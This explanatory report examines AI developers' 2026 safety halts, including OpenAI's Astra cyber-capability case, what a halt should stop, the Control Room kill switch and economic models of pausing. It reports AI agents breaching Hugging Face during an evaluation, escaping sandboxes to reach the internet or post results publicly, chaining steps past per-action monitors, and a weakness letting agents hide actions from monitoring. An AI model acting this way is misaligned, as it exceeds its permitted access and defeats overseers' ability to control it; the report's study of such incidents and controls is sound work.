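How long work would have to wait for a safeguard standard to be written probably depends on the area. For cybersecurity, a developer can limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users, which OpenAI's framework calls trust-based access. For AI self-improvement, the relevant users are the company's own researchers, and the danger arises during their work. Vetting customers would not reduce that danger, so the safeguards would have to apply to the model and the research process. Such a standard is much harder to write and even harder to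 meet.

### Astra reaches the top level

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its work in the summer of 2026. One was a security breach in July, when agents running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided task by task what could resume.

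The other reason was that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra itself. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

In the announcement, OpenAI said it was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet those controls, and introduced automated monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent.

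Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt", and the difference between slowing and halting became the main question about the case. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model. OpenAI could promise this only because it faced a safeguard threshold rather than an absolute red line, and in doing so it was predicting that its safeguards would be good enough.

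OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many Astra tasks also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

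The new monitoring used detectors that inspected the model's internal activity at every token (the small pieces of text a model processes) and passed anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators. If a breach of a critical security boundary seemed likely, the system alerted the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also said that the stronger security had brought great cost and delays to its research. Accepting these burdens made the company's commitment stronger evidence that it was willing to slow down.

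OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led tests, it worked out how to take over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and how to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

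In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It began rolling out the model on 3 September, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

### What stopped and what continued

The clause "halt further development" lists no exceptions. OpenAI applied its pauses to particular activities and for different lengths of time.

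| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Paused after the July breach | Task by task |
| Astra activities below the new security controls | Paused by 7 August | As each met the controls; many were still paused on 18 August |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Paused for two weeks | At a smaller scale, under stricter controls |
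| Largest planned frontier RL run | Held back for longer | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra activities that met the controls | Continued | Did not stop |
| Release of Astra | Delayed | From 3 September |

On a strict reading, OpenAI did less than the clause requires, because some Astra training continued. Training a model that may be Critical is further development regardless of the run's size. OpenAI described the runs it held back as work on future versions of Astra, which the clause plainly covers.

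The narrower halt has a practical justification, because a complete halt would stop some of the work needed to end it, such as testing to confirm that a model is Critical and training it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's decision to put safety work first fits that argument. But the framework contained no exception for safety work, though it could have. If a company adds the exception only when a model is approaching the threshold, it also gets to decide how broad the exception is.

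OpenAI can also defend itself on timing. Its framework requires the halt when a model has reached Critical. From 7 August until the announcement of 1 September, the company said publicly that Astra *might* have reached that level. By the time it confirmed the finding, the large run had already restarted and the company considered the safeguards good enough. On the narrowest reading, the clause did not apply while work was paused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined Astra to be Critical, but OpenAI's post that day still said "may".

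That defence fits poorly with how OpenAI treats uncertainty elsewhere. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Applying the same practice to Astra would have triggered the full halt on 7 August. The Preparedness Framework also requires extra protection during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI applied this requirement before it was certain, but applied the requirement to halt only in part.

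It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the pause. In its 18 August post, OpenAI cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it said it had paused for two weeks after the breach to harden its training systems. Yet Fortune reported that the company had told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Neither post gave dates for the two weeks, so the pause may have begun before anyone concluded that Astra could be Critical. The case is good evidence that a leading developer will hold back valuable training for safety reasons, at least for a few weeks, but weaker evidence that a written halt clause led it to do so.

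### When a Critical standard existed

Almost sixteen months passed between the April 2025 framework and the Astra announcement without the update that was supposed to come before any Critical model. OpenAI therefore had to work out its protections after it already had the model, which is the situation the halt clause was written for.

Part of the standard existed from the start. The controls that OpenAI listed on 7 August were specific enough for it to determine which activities met them, but they mainly concerned security and monitoring inside the company. By 18 August, OpenAI had defined stronger requirements for frontier research but had only started to implement them.

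The post of 1 September came closest to a public standard for Critical capabilities. It required safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. It also required safeguards to rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions by the model itself that could cause significant harm, both during development and after release. These aims are clear, but the post did not specify what level of performance would meet them.

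OpenAI published results from its tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prohibited cyber requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task, with production safeguards off | 56% | 0% |

Both results are large improvements, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI had further layers outside the model, including automated classifiers and stricter model behaviour for high-risk accounts, so the refusal score does not measure how often an attacker would succeed in practice. It also does not show whether the company would have held the model back at 85 percent. The 0 percent result came from a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, and it is reassuring about that situation, provided Astra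 did not recognise it as a test.

OpenAI clearly built better safeguards, but the results don't show whether it also adjusted its idea of "adequate", because it published no passing scores beforehand. If it had published them in April 2025, readers could learn much more from the same results.

OpenAI did not take the third way out during the halt, since the April 2025 framework stayed in place. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical, linked to that version. But OpenAI was already revising the framework, and had announced on 18 August that the changes would cover safeguards across training and deployment and reflect the capabilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

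OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by the start of December 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes new practices, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also says OpenAI paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

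These practices move OpenAI towards stopping by default. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not a test has found a Critical capability. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because safety arguments about AI models are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

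OpenAI has since proposed a version of this rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. The main test at the first limit would be whether people can still monitor how the models work. Because companies would have to provide this proof before a model exceeded the limit, nobody would have to decide what to halt in a model that had already exceeded it.

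The proposal would still need a workable trigger. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

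## What is stopped in a halt: training, internal use, release and model weights

When OpenAI held back work on Astra in August 2026, it had to decide which activities counted as "further development". A model goes through pretraining, RL, evaluation, internal use and public release, and its weights stay in storage throughout. A developer can stop work at one stage and continue at the others, so the danger a halt removes depends on which stages it covers.

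### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each stopped work at several stages in 2026. OpenAI suspended its staff's use of one model and described the case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In September it paused most work on its most capable models, and the news report *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes its wording. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra was halted on 28 September.

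On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed pauses in testing and training in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to pretraining in an essay that also covered a hold on some releases. The Associated Press summarised the essay in a report carried by WPXI. The table leaves out the August pauses over Astra.

| What stopped | Dates | Stated reason | Duration or exit condition | What continued |
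|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of a model built for very long tasks | Disclosed 20 July, after limited access had returned | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | New safeguards had to work in a trial | Further training and testing of the model |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Disclosed 31 August | Better alignment and security | Several weeks | Lower-risk RL environments |
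| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached the live internet | Proof that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; still held back on 18 November | Unauthorised behaviour | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Models already released |
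| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Moved from November to January | Protection of weights and better alignment | Enough progress by January, or a longer delay | Smaller-scale research and safety work |
| Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Misuse safeguards not yet good enough | Better detection and prevention of misuse | Existing products and updates to them |
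| Anthropic: full internal deployment of one advanced model | Announced 30 November | Need for more testing | Further tests and stronger monitoring | Limited internal use |

None of these halts was an absolute red line. Where the companies said what would end a halt, they named better protection or more evidence of safety.

### Pretraining

Only a halt before pretraining prevents a new model from existing. If there are no weights, nobody can misuse, steal or release them. This halt is also the simplest to carry out, because the developer does not start the job and can use the staff and chips for other work. A developer that interrupts a run still has the partly trained copies it saved and can resume from the latest one.

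It is hard to know when to halt training because developers cannot test a model before it exists. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), a Reuters article published by IOL, reported that researchers might not know how well a model performs until its training run ends. A rule triggered by test results therefore takes effect too late to prevent pretraining. Acting earlier requires a forecast, a compute limit or a default stop.

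Anthropic's delay works much like a default stop. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Ending the delay therefore depends on the company's own satisfaction, which is harder to define than a test score.

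Smaller research projects continue while a training run is delayed, and the run can use whatever they discover. A model that starts training in January may therefore be more capable than if it had started in November. Anthropic now partly addresses this by assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

The delay slows Anthropic's model development. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks would equal losing about 12 weeks of progress at the older pace,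 though the smaller projects will make up some of the loss.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog critical of Anthropic, points out that the company had already told investors about the risk of this delay in its share prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic wrote there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its shares still rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay was published. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

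### Reinforcement learning

During RL, unlike pretraining, a model may run code, search for information and use other tools, so it can do harm before anyone deploys it. According to OpenAI's technical account of the Hugging Face breach, the company began RL in May and June on several research models that it never intended to release, and one of them drove the attack.

The September incident also happened during training. An agent whose task was to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Such a halt prevents further unauthorised actions during training and stops the model from gaining new skills. The model keeps what it has already learned, and the pretrained model and any saved versions still exist.

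OpenAI decided not to train the September model any further, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised its behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company planned a new run with extra alignment measures and tests. Abandoning a model is more expensive than pausing its training because the computation already used is wasted.

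The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, after the September pause. The word *internal* suggests that customers could still use released models during the pause.

During the pause, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to prevent the September incident. It also had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training, this time without live internet access.

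According to OpenAI, this met its exit condition. The company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online undetected, which leaves open whether a harder route existed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

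OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom reports that the company had to accept this without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Cutting off a model's internet access also has a lasting drawback, because the model cannot practise on live websites and has to learn from stored or simulated ones.

### Evaluation

Testing can cause the harm it is meant to detect, especially when testers ask a model to attack computers. The July breach began in a cyber evaluation. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. It also reports that Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute said a possible cause was that the testers had not told the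 agents explicitly how they could use their internet access.

Stopping evaluation prevents incidents during testing, but the developer then learns less about what its model can do. If the model has not yet reached a threshold in any test, the developer may miss evidence that would trigger a stronger response.

Stopping evaluation can also make a halt difficult to end. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation, but the company could not resume until it had done more red-teaming, which it did using AI agents. Some models therefore had to run while evaluation was supposedly on hold. A rule that stops evaluation needs an exception for the tests required to lift the halt, with limits on where they take place.

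Testers can often avoid a complete stop by cutting network access. A model can attack simulated companies on an isolated network without endangering real ones. But the test is then less realistic, so it may miss abilities or behaviour that would appear on the open internet.

### Stopping a job that is already running

A decision to stop work is useful only if someone can carry it out quickly. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run went on for about two and a half hours before someone shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped at all.

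On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's supply of model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A research job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an ID.
2. The job sends this ID whenever it asks the model for output.
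3. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The 35-second delay comes from caching. The system stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests, so a job can still receive output briefly after the order. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

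Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI placed the switch in the inference engine because every program must go through it to reach the model. The code for each job is a poor place for a critical safety control because research teams write many different programs and change them often. If Control Room itself fails, the engine denies every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this rule already applied to frontier research in November and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

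Cutting off a model's output should stall a reinforcement learning run, because the model learns from its own attempts. Pretraining uses existing data instead, so a developer would have to end the training job itself. The job's ordinary code also keeps running after Control Room stops the output. If the model had already written and launched a program, that program might keep running too.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives an order, so they exclude the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster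 response. A quicker switch would not have changed the decision in June. OpenAI's August rule addresses that problem more directly, because under it staff should pause work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Internal use

If a halt bans only release, the developer can still use a dangerous model internally. Staff may give it access to private code, company systems and powerful tools, and the model can misuse that access even if no customer sees it.

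OpenAI had this problem with a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a security barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post results only on an internal channel, but it got past the limits of its sandbox and published them on a public website. Controls that checked one action at a time also missed cases where the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something its users would not have approved.

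OpenAI withdrew access to the model and used its failures to write new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It also gave staff better tools for inspecting and controlling the model's work. It then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

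After that trial, OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The trial was weak evidence because a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so continued monitoring under limited access was an important part of the test.

Revoking staff access is technically simple because the model runs on computers the developer controls. It keeps the model out of everyday work, but researchers may still train and test it. The disruption depends on how much the developer relies on the model, and grows as AI takes over more of its research.

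Internal use can also pass a model's abilities to its successors. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to produce training data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic probably held the larger model back because it would have cost more to run. But a company banned from releasing a dangerous model could use it in the same way to improve its next product.

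Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research during that time if it has approved the model for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model before using it to help build another. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the responsible agency extend it.

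Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research. That line is often unclear. For example, OpenAI made its long-running model safer through its work on remembering instructions, but the same skill would also make a model more useful on long tasks.

### Public release

Holding back a release protects against misuse by the public, who far outnumber the developer's staff. After a release, the developer can still withdraw the model if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights. Raj notes that OpenAI already has central systems for taking down models that it serves to customers.

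Delaying a model's release reduces some dangers more than others. Anthropic postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Customers are the main source of that risk, so keeping the models from them removes much of it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about safety, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. A model can also exceed its instructions when employees use it, so any internal use would need separate protection.

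OpenAI said in November that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic went further with one advanced model, delaying its full internal deployment to allow more testing and stronger monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

The effect of a release hold also depends on what counts as a new model. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding. Three weeks later, Amodei described the hold on other frontier models. An update to an existing product can add dangerous capabilities just as a new product can, so a rule that exempts updates would need to include a test of how much each one changes the model.

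A developer that delays a model loses sales and may lose its lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays". According to a Tech Trenches post, he has also said that holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders may still get access to an unreleased model. The same post says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

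### Stored weights

Finished models still exist after a halt in training, internal use or release. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and Control Room could not stop a copy on another company's computers. The developer could also end the halt whenever it chose and put the model back into use.

Restricting access to model weights reduces the risk of theft while letting work continue. Anthropic has begun to require highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This total suggests that protecting the weights takes a lot of work, though it doesn't separate out the flaws that could have exposed them.

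A stricter option is to seal the weights. A developer could encrypt them, move them to a machine with no network connection and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee could run the model. Researchers could not study or repair the model while it was sealed. The developer could unseal it if safeguards improved, so sealing suits a safeguard threshold, which allows the model to return.

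Deletion suits an absolute red line better. Karnofsky's if-then commitments come close to requiring it, since under them developers should not "even store" a model they cannot protect. The developer would have to find every copy, including backups, partly trained versions and any held by outside testers or cloud providers, and would lose evidence about what had gone wrong.

Deleting every copy of a model's weights would still leave the developer with the code, data and methods needed to retrain it. The main obstacle would be the cost of another training run, which falls as chips and training methods improve. Deletion also would not affect other models already trained on the deleted model's output.

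## Irreversible harm as a reason to stop whatever the safeguards

The companies that halted work in 2026 could resume once their safeguards or evidence improved. An absolute red line does not allow this, so justifying one requires a reason that holds even when the safeguards are good. One candidate is that some harms are irreversible. A company cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, or bring back the victims of a pandemic. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, and their results support stopping for a while much more readily than stopping for good.

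### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. An owner who preserves the land today can still build next year, but cannot restore it after building. If the owner may learn in the meantime what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Even an owner who cares only about average outcomes, and not about risk, should count this value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

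The OECD describes quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, so it disappears if nothing can be learned by waiting.

The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights, and less reliable when the decision-maker can choose how much to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that irreversibility justifies caution more widely than economists had recognised. But the effect does not hold when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

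The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) applied the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle for cases where regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. Regulators should then accept a cost now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, which he describes as buying an "option". He adds a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. The first principle fits a temporary stop well, because the option is worth buying only if regulators might use it.

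### A two-period model

Suppose a developer can build a system now or wait one period. There is a probability *p* that the system would cause an irreversible catastrophe, with a loss of *L*. Otherwise it brings a benefit of *B*. Waiting reduces the benefit to a fraction *d* of what it would have been. By the end of the wait, the developer will know whether the system is safe, and will build it only if it is. The expected values are:

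- build now: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- wait and learn: *d*(1 − *p*)*B*
- never build: 0

Waiting is better than building now if the expected loss it avoids exceeds the expected benefit lost to the delay, that is, if *pL* is greater than (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*B*. With *p* = 2 percent, *d* = 0.95 and *B* = 1, waiting is better once *L* exceeds about 2.45, even though the system is 98 percent likely to be safe. At that threshold, the catastrophe would be about two and a half times as bad as success would be good.

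Now suppose that waiting teaches the developer nothing and does not make the system safer. Building later is then worth *d* times as much as building now, so the developer should build at once if building is worthwhile and never build otherwise. A stop is justified only if *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*B*, which here means *L* must be above 49.

| Loss *L* | Build now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Never build |
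|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.22 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0 |

When the loss is 10, building now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it is still a mistake if the developer could wait and learn. When the loss is 60, building without learning first is worse than never building, but waiting to learn is better than both. A permanent stop is never the best choice in this model as long as waiting will settle the question.

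The loss needed to justify a permanent stop is 20 times the loss needed to justify a temporary one. That ratio equals 1/(1 − *d*), so it depends on how much of the benefit the delay uses up, not on *p*. If the delay used up half the benefit, the ratio would fall to two, and a temporary stop would need a loss of 24.5. A long moratorium therefore needs a much larger loss to justify it than a short pause does.

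Real investigations are rarely conclusive. If an investigation would expose half of all dangerous systems and never raise a false alarm, waiting would be the best choice once *L* exceeded about 4.7. If it would expose only a tenth of them, the threshold would be about 17. Even a fairly poor investigation can therefore justify a pause. But systems that pass may still be dangerous, so with the investigation that catches half, a permanent stop becomes the best choice once *L* exceeds 98.

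Waiting can also make a system safer without revealing anything new about it. If engineers used the time to halve *p* to 1 percent, a pause would be justified once *L* exceeded about 3.8. A permanent stop is therefore justified only if waiting would yield no new information and safety work has stalled while the remaining risk is still too high.

### What would make the stop absolute

Safeguards lower *p*, the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe were 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, a developer facing a *p* of 2 percent should wait to build until safeguards bring it below about 0.1 percent. For any finite loss, some level of risk is low enough. Irreversibility raises the standard that safeguards must meet, but it does not by itself justify stopping whatever the safeguards.

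One way to close that gap is to treat the loss as infinite, as some people would for human extinction. Then reducing *p* is not enough unless it reaches zero. But stopping also carries some chance of extinction, for example from a pandemic that advanced AI could have prevented, so an infinite loss would count against stopping as well.

A better argument is that *p* has a floor. Perhaps no available safeguard can bring the risk low enough, or no test can show that one has. An absolute red line would make sense if that floor were too high for the size of the loss and nobody expected it to fall. This argument depends on the limits of safety engineering and testing as much as on irreversibility, so it would weaken if those limits changed.

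### Events that nobody can reverse

Publishing weights fits the model closely because the developer chooses when to publish and cannot undo it. People also keep finding better prompts, tools and training methods, so a published model may become more dangerous after release. A developer that hosts the model instead can offer most of its benefits while monitoring how people use it. Holding back the weights might then sacrifice only 1 percent of the benefit, and with *p* at 2 percent, waiting would be better once *L* exceeded 0.49. The case for delaying publication is therefore much stronger than the case for delaying every kind of access. It weakens if another developer has already published an equally capable model, because holding back then prevents little harm.

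Theft is different because it can happen during the wait. If thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing a dangerous model's weights before the developer learns the truth, and the theft would cause the full loss, the threshold for waiting doubles to 4.9. Waiting is still worth it in many cases, but the risk of theft is a reason to pause before training rather than after.

However, a developer can learn more once the model exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects moderate safety progress before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), then a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months. Researchers could study the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Fast progress might continue for about another year, followed by several slower years and a long period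 with few gains. If he is right, the best time for a short pause is after the model exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Someone could steal the model's weights during that pause, so its value depends on how well the developer secures them.

Someone other than the developer usually commits the irreversible act of releasing a pathogen. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after a customer has used it to make a weapon, but the weapon will still exist. A rule meant to preserve the option has to apply while the developer can still cut off the dangerous help. Waiting can also reduce *L* if governments use the time to improve disease surveillance and stockpile protective equipment. That would be a reason to delay access even if the developer learned nothing about the model.

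Losing human control could do the most harm because people might never get another chance to correct the mistake. It is also the hardest case to fit into the option-value model. People may lose control gradually as organisations hand over more decisions, so there may be no clear last moment at which to wait. Giving the system real power would also be the most informative experiment, but it could itself cause the harm. Option value still favours small, reversible steps, such as limited internal use before wider access. It supports a full stop when the next step would be hard to reverse and people could still learn something from a safer experiment.

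### Delay also costs lives

Stopping can also cause irreversible harm. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might develop cures for disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, they would have the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the probability that the launch annihilates humanity, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *p* below about 97 percent.

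In the two-period model, success gives each person 1,360 extra years of life and catastrophe takes away 40. The loss is only about 3 percent of the benefit, far below the 245 percent at which a pause would be worthwhile when *p* is 2 percent. The loss looks small because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, but he leaves that perspective to future work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says he would not endorse counting only living people, all things considered.

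Life expectancy is also an average, so it would rise in the same model if a launch killed nine people in ten and the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would regard that as a good outcome, so a rise in life expectancy alone does not make a gamble acceptable.

Bostrom's next model lets the developer choose when to launch. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and declines at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is

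*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
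| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest delays are optimal when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait captures most of the gain. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes almost no progress, never launching is optimal, the same result as an absolute red line.

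These figures probably overstate the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 means 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1 percent of the world's population. Bostrom uses the higher rate because it matches an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die late in life. Superintelligence would also need time to develop treatments and get them to patients, so a day's delay would not cause 170,000 deaths.

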